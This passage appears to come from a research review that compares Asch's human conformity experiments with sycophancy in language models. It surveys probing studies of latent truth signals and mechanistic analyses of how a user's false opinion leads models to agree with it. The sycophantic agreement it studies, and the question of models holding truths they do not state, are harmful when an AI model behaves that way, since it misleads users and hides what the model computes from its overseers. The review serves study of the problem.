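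Students who yielded at the level of judgement decided that they were wrong and the others were right. They could decide this even though the lines looked the same to them as before. One student who gave ten wrong answers said his own choice had often still looked best to him, but he assumed the others were correct. Another, who yielded eight times, described himself as "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." Some of these students thought that giving their own answers would spoil the experiment.

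Subjects who yielded at the level of action saw the lines clearly, did not assume that the majority knew better, and went along to avoid standing out. Asch's main example is a student who made eight errors. He said that the majority's answers kept looking wrong to him and that he had sometimes given answers he knew were wrong. But when asked why, he said first that he had probably been mistaken, and only then that he didn't want to look foolish. Even this example includes some of the self-doubt that defines yielding in judgement, and Asch acknowledges that many of his subjects did not fit clearly into one group.

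Self-doubt seems to have been common among those who yielded often. Asch asked 94 students whether, when they had disagreed with the majority, they had felt that a ruler would prove them right. Of those who never yielded, 87% said yes, compared with 41% of those who had made between eight and eleven errors. If the frequent yielders had merely been hiding what they knew, most of them should have been confident about the answers they gave against the group. Their low figure is some evidence that doubt contributed to their yielding, although being interviewed about their mistakes may also have made them less sure of themselves.

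The interviews have other weaknesses. Asch notes that many answers were guarded, and his team changed the questions as the research went on. When 58 students estimated how often they had gone against their own first choice, nearly all of those who had yielded gave too low a number. The average shortfall was four errors. Asch thought they were mostly unwilling to admit how often they had yielded, but he believed some were truly confused. A student who denies yielding might therefore have misperceived the lines, fooled himself afterwards, or felt embarrassed.

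Asch credits his colleague Dorothy Dinnerstein with the idea of separating appearance from judgement by asking people how long the lines look to them, rather than which lines are equal. Someone who thinks his eyes are deceiving him could then report what he sees without contradicting the group about the facts. A false report could mean either that the lines looked different to him or that he was unwilling to admit how they looked, so researchers would still need other evidence.

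### Looking for the answer in the brain

In 2005 Berns, Chappelow and colleagues, in *Neurobiological Correlates of Social Conformity and Independence During Mental Rotation*, used brain scans to investigate the same question. The 32 participants each saw two pictures of three-dimensional shapes and had to decide whether one could be rotated to match the other. Before they answered, the screen showed the answers of four other people, who were actors. In a separate round, the answers came from computers.

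Participants were wrong 13.8% of the time when they saw no one else's answer, 32% when computers gave the wrong answer, and 41% when the actors did. The computers raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points and the actors raised it by 27, so about two thirds of the effect did not require a human majority.

The researchers reasoned that if people conformed by making a conscious decision, the scans should show changes in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. A change in perception should instead affect areas further back that process what people see. Participants had more activity in the visual cortex and the right intraparietal sulcus when they adopted a wrong answer from the actors than when they adopted one from the computers. The intraparietal sulcus is a fold towards the back of the brain that is also active when people rotate shapes in their minds. The researchers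 found no corresponding difference in the prefrontal cortex. When participants resisted the actors, the amygdala was more active, which the researchers took as a sign of the emotional strain of standing alone.

Berns and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a conscious decision to conform, and they note that other researchers have linked the intraparietal sulcus to decision making. Each participant conformed only five or six times on average, so the scans could easily have missed a change at the front of the brain. A newspaper article, *What Other People Say May Change What You See*, was less careful and described the areas involved in conformity as entirely devoted to perception.

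Greater activity in a visual area also has several possible explanations. The shapes may have looked different to participants, or participants may have examined them more closely because other people had disagreed. The researchers found no extra activity in these areas before the shapes appeared, which suggests that the actors' answers had not already drawn more attention. Participants may still have looked more closely once the shapes were on the screen. A scan can show that the majority's answer affected the brain while a person was working on the problem, but not what the person saw.

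The right answer was also much less obvious than in Asch's task. People can see at a glance that two lines differ by an inch, but they have to work out whether two rotated shapes match. Of the 29 people who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 59% said they had sometimes gone with the majority because they were unsure, and only one admitted going along while sure of the right answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about yielding in action, where the person knows the right answer and gives another.

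### Two models of a dissociation

The two bodies of research involve different conflicts. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a person who has measured the lines sincerely says that they are equal, but how the lines look still conflicts with that belief. Someone who has given up a childhood theory is in the same position if the old theory still seems true to them. In Asch's experiments, a student who yields in action sees the lines as unequal and believes they are, so his statement that they are equal conflicts with his belief.

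A student who yields in judgement sees correctly but distrusts what he sees, and he sincerely reports what he has come to believe. Asch also found students who were convinced that the majority was right but reported what they saw anyway, because they thought the experiment required it.

| Case | How things look | What the person believes | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer lines after measuring | wrong | right | right |
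| Yielding in judgement | right | wrong | wrong |
| Yielding in action | right | right | wrong |
| Reporting what one sees despite doubting it | right | wrong | right |

Yielding in judgement resembles the illusion, except that the appearance is correct and the belief that replaces it is false. The student rejects the appearance because of other people's testimony rather than a measurement. The appearance outlasts his sincere change of belief, so it meets the definition of persistence. A student who yields in action never rejects the appearance. He keeps an ordinary belief and chooses not to express it.

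The two kinds of yielding look the same from the outside, because in both the student sees the lines correctly and gives a wrong answer. To tell them apart, an observer has to find out what he believes. Sycophantic agreement in language models raises a similar difficulty, since a correct internal signal and a wrong answer do not show whether anything in the model corresponds to the student's belief.

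One way to test this in people is to have them write their answers privately, which removes the social pressure. A student who yielded only in action, to avoid standing out, should then give the right answer, while one who yielded in judgement should still give the wrong one because he thinks it is true. Asch's follow-up could not separate the two. When he showed students some of the lines again, they all judged them correctly, but he had already told them that the majority had been acting on his instructions, which removed both the social pressure and the reason to trust the majority.

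## Correct answers recovered from wrong ones when no one is pressing the model

The students in Asch's experiments made almost no mistakes when they wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. Language models, by contrast, often answer plain questions wrongly even when the prompt contains no user's opinion. A probe can sometimes recover the right answer from the model's hidden states when its stated answer is wrong. Researchers commonly describe models in such cases as knowing more than they show.

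This suggests that the model reaches a correct verdict that is lost before the output. A more mundane explanation is that the output scores already separate true from false, but the threshold between YES and NO is in the wrong place. Only a lost verdict could resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion, because a misplaced threshold doesn't require two conflicting states.

### Early truth probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it which statements were true. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and saved the hidden state for each. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so the probe's scores for them, p(yes) and p(no), should add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for the probe weights that minimize the average of

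[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]².

The squared difference penalizes scores that don't add up to 1. A probe could meet that requirement by scoring everything at 0.5, so the minimum term rewards pushing one of the two scores towards 0.

Averaged across five models and ten datasets, this probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the models' own answers. The researchers also tried a much simpler correction, moving the threshold between the two answers until the model gave each one half the time. This raised the model's accuracy to 67.2%, closing 4.4 points of the 8.4-point gap between the models' answers and the probe.

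In another test, they began the prompt with several incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most models' accuracy, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The figures for UnifiedQA's answers already include the threshold correction, so a misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain the drop.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements, and called their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Liu and colleagues questioned this way of describing the results. Their study of GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which produced the Sting example, distinguished several ways in which a probe and a model's answer can disagree:

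- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
- In "deception", a label they took from Azaria and Mitchell, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They add that this is not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.
- In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

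Confident disagreements were rare on two of the researchers' three datasets. The exception was CREAK, a collection of true and false claims. GPT-J's answers there were right 50.4% of the time, about what a model would score by giving the same answer to every claim, while the probe's were right 71.0% of the time. The researchers suspected that a better prompt would have changed the CREAK results substantially.

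Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers a probe gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. A slightly higher probability for the right answer is weak evidence of a firm verdict inside the model. On a set of science questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time and the probe's 88.6%, but a weighted average of their probabilities raised accuracy to 90.5%. If the output contained only a less accurate version of the information the probe reads, combining the two shouldn't have helped.

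The comparison also favoured the probes because they had trained on labelled examples of each task and the models had not. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe's on two of the three datasets.

### Answers that vary between attempts

A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used this variation to find out which errors a probe could correct. They studied four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

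They first found that how well a probe works depends on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", it works best on the answer itself, "Hartford". For one version of Mistral-7B on trivia questions, a probe had an AUC of 0.85 at the answer and 0.71 at the last token. The best measure based only on output scores reached 0.75.

The researchers then generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This barely helped when the model usually got the question right. The gains were much larger, sometimes 30 to 40 percentage points, when the model switched between a right and a wrong answer, gave many different answers, or usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one.

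If a model's answers to a question vary, it has no settled answer for the internal signal to contradict. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is a better candidate for a real conflict, though the probe can pick the right answer only if the model sometimes produces it. These consistent errors were also hard to identify from the hidden states. A probe trained to recognize them had an AUC of 0.67 in the same Mistral model, compared with 0.84 for questions that drew many different answers.

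Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a probe trained on one dataset worked on the others. It usually beat chance but rarely did better than the output scores alone. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that require similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models encode several notions of truth. This makes it harder to infer from a probe's success on one kind of question that it has found a general signal of truth.

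### Facts a model can rank but not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines hidden knowledge without using a threshold. For each question, K is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some method that uses its internal states gets a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

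One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma-2-9B's candidate answers included two correct ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by how likely the model was to generate them put "BMW" first and ordered three of the eight pairs correctly. Ranking them by P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether a candidate answer is correct, ordered five pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly.

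But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465 and "Volvo" a score of 0.080. With the usual threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected both correct answers. The ranking was perfect only in the sense that both scored higher than the wrong answers.

The full experiment used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe had a higher average K than the output-based methods for all three models and all four types of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% higher for Gemma-2-9B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

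Moving a threshold can't close this gap, because it doesn't change the order of the candidates. But the probe was trained on labelled examples from about 2,000 similar questions, so part of its lead may come from what it learned about typical right answers. The researchers also tried only three output-based methods, so another might do as well as the probe.

Gekhman and colleagues compare their most extreme cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison suggests a reason to doubt that these cases are conflicts. Someone who can't recall a name may recognize it immediately when someone else says it, without having rejected it first. Similarly, the probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after the researcher supplies the candidate answer. That state might contain evidence that "Volvo Buses" is correct even if nothing in the model favoured that answer while it was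 generating "BMW".

### Sums and common misconceptions

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and read its hidden state at the equals sign, before any answer had appeared. They trained one set of probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer and another to predict the first digit of the correct answer. Half of the model's answers in the dataset were wrong, yet in the last layers both sets of probes were right more than 90% of the time.

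The probes might have learned to do the additions themselves, since the hidden states also contain the two numbers being added. To check, the researchers trained probes on an early layer, and these recovered the digits of both numbers almost perfectly. But probes couldn't recover the sum with high accuracy until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have recovered the sum as soon as both numbers were available.

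This is good evidence that the model's own computation contributes something. But Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining "partial, noisy information about the result", which the model itself may fail to decode fully, than reading a clean representation of the right answer. For example, an approximate sum could be enough for a trained probe to identify the right first digit, even if the model never reached an exact answer. The model would then have failed to finish the calculation rather than overridden a correct result.

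Questions that invite common misconceptions may be a better place to look for an internal truth signal that contradicts a model's answer, because models often answer them confidently but wrongly. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared probes with output-based measures on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. In the four models compared, the probes had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while the output-based measures, which included P(True), had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64.

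The advantage disappeared on more ordinary questions. In Qwen2-7B, P(True) scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on three other datasets, and a measure based on hidden states scored between 0.91 and 0.97. The researchers attribute the difference to how confident the model is when it is wrong. If a model assigns a high probability to a popular myth, its confidence doesn't help determine whether the myth is true.

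The output-based measures were close to chance on TruthfulQA, so changing the threshold could not have made them useful. The results on these questions are therefore some of the best evidence that a hidden state can contain information about truth that the output does not express. But the probes were trained on labelled examples of misconceptions, and may have learned to recognize common false beliefs. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on the other three datasets. Training on several datasets together raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models, which suggests that those models have a broader signal, though a probe may not find it from misconceptions alone.

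Cho and colleagues also pushed Qwen2-7B's hidden states along the probe's direction while it answered. The model's error rate was 56% without a push, 52% with a push towards "correct" and 61% with a push the other way. Random pushes had almost no effect. The direction therefore has some influence on what the model says, but a four-point drop in errors is weak evidence that the push released a judgement the model had already fully formed.

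### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ran the cleanest test of the threshold explanation in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, 600 sets of premises and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether a proposed conclusion followed from them. Each set came with one valid conclusion and one made invalid by a single edit. For instance, "the application builds successfully and the module has been tested" might become "the module builds successfully and the application has been tested".

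The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers had generated by fixed rules. Changing the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference.

The researchers then trained a probe on the model's hidden states. The premises followed 30 patterns of deduction, each written out for 20 topics. The researchers always tested the probe on a pattern they had left out of its training. The probe had an AUC of 0.96 and classified about 90% of the conclusions correctly.

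Part of this success came from the conclusions alone, since invalid ones sometimes sound less plausible. A probe on states computed without the premises still scored 0.82. But when the edit swapped the roles of two things and kept the same words, that probe fell to 0.59, while a probe on states computed with the premises scored 0.92. So the model had done some of the reasoning, even though its answers were useless.

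### The margin as a dot product

To find where the verdict was lost, Villuri and colleagues examined the answer margin. If h is the last hidden state, and w(YES) and w(NO) are the unembedding weights for the two answers, the margin is a single dot product, like a probe's score:

m = w(YES) · h − w(NO) · h = [w(YES) − w(NO)] · h = u · h.

A model that has to choose between the two answers says YES when the margin m is above 0 and NO when it is below. Its answers can be wrong because u points in an unhelpful direction, so valid conclusions don't get higher margins than invalid ones. They can also be wrong when valid conclusions do get higher margins, because 0 is a bad threshold for separating the two groups.

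In Qwen3-0.6B, valid conclusions usually had higher margins than invalid ones (AUC 0.89, without a probe or any training). But every margin was above 0, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model answered YES to every conclusion.

An invented example with four conclusions shows how this works:

| Conclusion | Valid? | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 3 |
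|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| B | yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| C | no | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| D | no | 1.9 | YES | NO |

With the threshold at 0, all four answers are YES and two are wrong. With the threshold at 3 and the same margins, all four are right. A threshold can separate them because both valid conclusions have higher margins than both invalid ones, which gives the margin an AUC of 1. If B and D swapped margins, the AUC would be 0.5 and no threshold would get all four right.

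The researchers tried the same repair on the real margins. They chose the threshold using 29 of the 30 patterns of deduction, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. The best threshold, about 2.9, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin gave the same result, and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

Including four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, raising accuracy to 81.4%. The examples lowered the average margin to almost exactly 0 but largely preserved the order of the margins, so they seem to have helped mainly by shifting the margins relative to the threshold. Letting the model write out its reasoning at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any single threshold achieved. This suggests that the extra text let the model work through more of the problem.

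Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 combinations where the labels had a natural meaning, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from 0, while the quality of the ranking changed much less. Qwen3-0.6B said YES to nearly everything even before any post-training, which suggests that a model can have this bias without being trained on human approval.

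### Distinguishing a bad threshold from a hidden verdict

When a model's answers contain no information about the truth, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible explanations, or regimes, by comparing the AUC of the margin with that of a probe:

| Regime | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a better threshold |
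| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | information from the hidden states |
| Absent | low | about as low | nothing the probe can find |

In the concealed regime, the hidden state separates true from false, but the output weights u don't capture the difference. In the absent regime, the probe recovers no information beyond what the margin already contains. This doesn't quite prove that the model didn't compute whether the answer was true, because a linear probe could miss information stored nonlinearly.

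Real models can fall between these categories. In Qwen3-0.6B, the margin's AUC was 0.076 below the probe's, so some information was concealed even though the threshold was the main problem. This difference shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version, where the margin scored 0.980 and the probe 0.989. The larger models' margins also fell on both sides of 0, so they had no comparable threshold problem.

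A small difference in AUC can still matter for particular questions. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 items wrong, and the probe classified 63% of those correctly. But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%, so it must also have misclassified about 30 items that the model got right. The probe was right more often than not when the two disagreed, but it was far from a reliable record of what the model had computed.

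The 8-billion-parameter model scored only 84.8%, below the smaller model, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers restricted it to those two words, it scored 94.3%.

### The maze control

To test whether a probe with enough labelled examples will always find something, Villuri and colleagues wrote problems in which an ant follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and asked whether a stated final position was correct. Every wrong position was the correct one for some other set of instructions, so the position alone didn't show whether it was correct. A probe given only the position had an AUC of 0.500, which is chance.

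Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model could not follow the path and held almost no information about the correct answer for the probe to find. The probe can therefore score poorly when the model has not computed the answer.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, or 0.09 and 0.20 above chance, so the margin lacked more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Villuri and colleagues treat this as a smaller version of the logic result, but the proportions differ, and a threshold explains less of the gap here, in the task that best controls for plausible wording. Both signals were weak, though, and a model that only partly follows the ant's path hardly has a firm internal answer for its output to contradict.

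### Failures that a new threshold cannot repair

Some changes to the instructions also disrupt the order of the margins. When Villuri and colleagues told the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the margin's AUC was 0.03 for one order of the options, meaning that almost every valid conclusion ranked below almost every invalid one. A new threshold can't fix that, but swapping the two letters would, because the model had separated valid from invalid conclusions very well and attached the wrong letter to each.

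In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in larger open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked each model whether a proposed answer was correct, then reversed what "Yes" and "No" meant, either by defining "No" as correct and "Yes" as incorrect or by asking whether the answer was incorrect.

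The first probe, trained under the ordinary question, had an AUC of 0.82 there but only 0.64 when "No" meant correct. The model's own margin did no better, at 0.62. From these results alone, the model might have seemed to lose information about which answers were right.

To remove the effect of the instructions, the researchers compared hidden states for the same question and answer under different instructions. Since the content was the same, any difference between two states had to come from the instructions. Most of these differences lay along a few directions, typically about eight. The researchers arranged those directions as the columns of a matrix E and removed them from the probe's weights w:

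w′ = (I − EEᵀ) w.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and EEᵀw is the part of w along the instruction directions. Changes along those directions therefore don't affect the corrected probe. Its AUC was 0.78 when "No" meant correct, though the researchers had not used that instruction to find the directions. A probe trained for that instruction scored 0.81, which confirms that the information was still in the hidden states.

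The same correction worked on other judgements. When the researchers asked about safety with a negated question, the original probe scored 0.48 and the corrected one 0.89. The problem appeared mostly in the later layers, after the judgement had become readable. Under ordinary conditions, pushing hidden states along the original probe's direction also moved the model's margin towards the corresponding answer.

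These cases fit the concealed regime much better than Qwen3-0.6B does, because the margins had lost much of their order while the hidden states had kept most of theirs. But the model's failure was in translating a judgement into an unusual reply. A person who knows that an answer is correct may also say "yes" out of habit when the instructions require "no". Such a slip shows that a judgement can survive a wrong reply, but the person has neither doubted the judgement nor rejected it for another.

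### How much of the gap is a bad threshold

In the YES-to-everything experiment, a badly placed threshold caused most of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. The probe classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly, compared with 50% for the model's answers, and moving the threshold recovered 31 points of that 39.8-point gap (78%). A similar correction recovered about half of the gap in the study by Burns and colleagues. On the short maze paths, the margin contained less than half of what the probe could read, and on the factual questions of Gekhman and colleagues, moving the threshold could not have reduced the gap at all.

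Villuri and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence supports this for short logical problems in models with up to 8 billion parameters. It doesn't cover rare facts or popular misconceptions, where researchers have found large differences between probes and output probabilities. Still, their work sets a reasonable standard, which is that researchers should measure the margin and adjust its threshold before claiming that a probe has found hidden knowledge.

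They also show why a probe's success on freely written answers needs checking. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, including its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a reader could have spotted many of the errors.

The miscalibrated regime is the least promising for the comparison with an illusion. In the invented example, conclusion C is invalid, but its margin of 2.4 means the model's scores still favour YES, though less strongly than for A and B. C is classed as NO only when a researcher sets a threshold by looking at other conclusions. By contrast, a person who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees one as longer, without comparing them with other pairs.

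A user's false opinion could produce wrong answers in the same undramatic way, by adding a similar amount to the margin on every question.

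## What a user's false opinion changes inside the model

Researchers who have looked inside models report that a user's false opinion does more than add a fixed amount to the score of the option the user names, which would leave the order of the other options unchanged. Their descriptions of what happens differ. On some accounts, the model reaches the correct answer and later layers override it, while on others the opinion prevents the model from reaching that answer.

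### Misleading examples

The idea of an override comes from research in which no user stated an opinion. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models prompts that contained several worked examples followed by a new item to classify, and read a prediction from each layer. The examples were correct in some prompts and incorrect in others. The models behaved similarly with both kinds of examples in the early layers. At a certain "critical layer" the predictions separated sharply, and after that accuracy with the incorrect examples got steadily worse. Stopping at the critical layer would have given better answers than running the model to the end, so the researchers called the effect overthinking.

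"Overthinking the Truth" traces part of the overthinking to attention heads in the late layers that attend to the examples in the prompt and copy the false information in them. Disabling these heads reduced the overthinking.

This fits the definition of an override, but the late step may not be an error. If a prompt labels four glowing film reviews "negative", labelling the fifth one "negative" is a reasonable interpretation of the task. A user who says the capital of Australia is Sydney hasn't redefined the task in this way.

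### The heads that respond to a user's error

Pandey looked for an override in conversations where the user is wrong, using two tasks. In one, a user says "I believe the answer to" a trivia question is such and such, and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, the model judges whether an isolated statement is true or false. The two tasks used different questions. For each attention head, Pandey averaged the output at the last token over the prompts with a false claim, did the same for those with a true claim, and measured how far apart the averages were:

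importance = ‖ average output (false) − average output (true) ‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A head has high importance if its output depends heavily on whether the claim is true.

Pandey then checked whether the same heads were most important in both tasks. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 in one task were also in the top 15 in the other, where chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, which ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction was between 40% and 87%, with a median of 67%. When the second task was instead a factual one that required no judgement of right and wrong, Gemma-2-2B's overlap fell to 5 of 15.

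This is good evidence that models distinguish a user's false claims from true ones, using many of the heads that respond to false statements in general. It is weaker evidence about why a model agrees, because both halves of the comparison contain an opinion. A head that made the model defer equally to every user would have the same average output in both halves, so its importance would be zero. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's opinion.

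The averages also combine cases where the model agreed with the user's wrong opinion and cases where it resisted. Gemma-2-2B agreed with only 28% of the wrong opinions, so its error signal could come mostly from the other 72%. To show that a model registers an error and agrees anyway, a researcher has to find the signal in the cases where it agreed.

Qwen3-8B comes closer to this, because it agreed with every wrong opinion in Pandey's test set. Even so, 25 of its top 34 heads were the same in both tasks, and a probe trained on its hidden states to tell wrong opinions from right ones also had an AUC of 0.85 on isolated statements. This apparent dissociation may only reflect a misplaced threshold, as in the small model that said YES to every conclusion. Qwen3-8B got only 50% of the isolated statements right, which is what a model scores by always giving the same answer. If its answer margins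 were lower for wrong opinions than for right ones, then the threshold was the problem and no later step had to override anything.

### Disabling the shared heads

Pandey next set the output of Gemma-2-2B's 13 shared heads to zero. The model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. The effect was specific to them, since disabling them moved the margin by 3.91, compared with 0.61 for other heads with equally large output weights.

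The model agreed more often with these heads disabled, so they must have been helping it disagree. The experiment therefore shows that Gemma-2-2B uses its error signal when it resists a user's false opinion. It doesn't show what happened to the signal in the 28% of cases where the model already agreed with the heads active, which are the cases relevant to an override. A test with correct opinions would also help, because disabling the heads might have made the model more likely to agree with any opinion.

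The steady accuracy on isolated statements is also odd. If the model used these heads to judge such statements, it should have become less accurate without them. Perhaps other heads can do the same work, or the shared heads respond to falsehood but the model doesn't need them to judge it.

Disabling the shared heads cut agreement by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but raised it in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages made no clear difference, which Pandey attributes to large models having several parts that do the same work. Pandey also removed the whole direction that separates wrong opinions from right ones, which had a clearer effect across model sizes. In Gemma-2-27B, this raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%.

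Pandey also used the logit lens to look for the point of override, measuring at each layer the gap between prompts where the model ended up resisting the user and prompts where it ended up agreeing. In Gemma-2-2B the gap peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and shrank to 8.9 by the last layer. Pandey takes this to mean that the model detects the error and then overrides that detection. But the peak shows only that the two groups of prompts differed most at layer 19. For there to be an override, the prompts ending in agreement must have favoured the correct answer at that layer and changed later. In Llama-3.1-70B the gap was largest at the last layer, so even this indirect sign of an override was missing.

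### From Llama-3.1 to Llama-3.3

Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same pretrained model as Llama-3.1-70B and changed only the post-training. Pandey found that agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared attention heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the direction for wrong opinions raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. Pandey interprets these results to mean that the new training weakened the path from the error signal to agreement but left the signal in place.

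That would make sense if the older model had registered errors and overridden them. But the shared heads distinguish true claims from false ones, and any model that can tell the difference should have some, whether or not it is sycophantic. Their survival shows that the newer model didn't become less agreeable by acquiring a new way to detect errors, but not whether the older model's error signal was active each time it agreed.

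Pandey acknowledges several limits. All twelve models have open weights, and each test is a single exchange. The importance score is an approximation, which Pandey could check head by head only in models with up to 8 billion parameters. The results at 70 billion parameters come from two versions of one model. Pandey uses "lying" to mean only that a linear signal separates true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent, although the paper's title refers to what language models know.

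### A preference that never becomes strong

Wang and colleagues used four-option questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before each one. Seven models of similar size, most with about 7 billion parameters, chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). A model that picked at random would match the user 25% of the time. The models' rates overstate sycophantic agreement in the sense used here, because they include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway.

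To see how the answers developed, the researchers applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer they rescaled the four output scores so that the least favoured option got 0 and the most favoured got 1:

decision score of option x = (z(x) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Output scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, for example, become 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

In the first ten layers, neither the correct option nor the user's option stood out, whether or not the user gave an opinion. Between about layers 16 and 19, the model began to favor the correct option if the user gave no opinion, but otherwise it increasingly favored the user's option and never strongly favored the correct one.

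Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, and the user's opinion does prevail over something the model learned in training. But this report calls it non-formation, because the researchers found no point during the run at which the model settled on the correct answer and then dropped it.

This evidence is limited because the logit lens may have missed an early preference for the correct answer, and an average over many questions could hide a minority where the correct answer led for a few layers. The researchers also transplanted hidden states between runs. Putting the state from the plain question into the run that included the user's opinion reduced Llama's agreement by 36%, and the reverse transplant induced agreement. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where the hidden state already contains the finished answer, so the transplants are weak evidence of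 how the model reached it.

### How an opinion redirects the search for an answer

Chen and colleagues studied the earlier steps in much more detail, using Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept only science, medicine and engineering questions that the model answered correctly even after they swapped the options' letters or texts. A user's wrong opinion could change Llama-3.1-8B's answer to 32.8% of these questions. All the later measurements come from cases where the answer changed, which therefore meet the narrow definition of sycophantic agreement.

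The researchers compared three versions of each question. In their example, the correct answer is helium, option D. The first version contains no opinion, and the model answers D. In the second, the user says the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model agrees. The third contains no opinion but swaps the letters for helium and hydrogen, so the model correctly answers B. The second and third versions both change the model's answer from D to B, but only the second does so with an opinion. Comparing them lets the researchers separate how the model processes an opinion from how it ordinarily finds an answer.

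At each layer, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the plain version and put it into one of the other two. They measured how far this brought back the original answer:

recovery = (Δ after the transplant − Δ before it) / (Δ in the plain version − Δ before it),

where Δ is the output score for D minus the score for B. If Δ is 4 in the plain version, −2 with the opinion and 1 after the transplant, recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

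In the version with exchanged letters, recovery in Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. With the logit lens, all four options also stayed close to 25% until layer 17, so the model starts to retrieve its answer there. But in the version with an opinion, recovery began to rise around layer 12. The last token's hidden state therefore contained something about the user's opinion several layers before it contained an answer.

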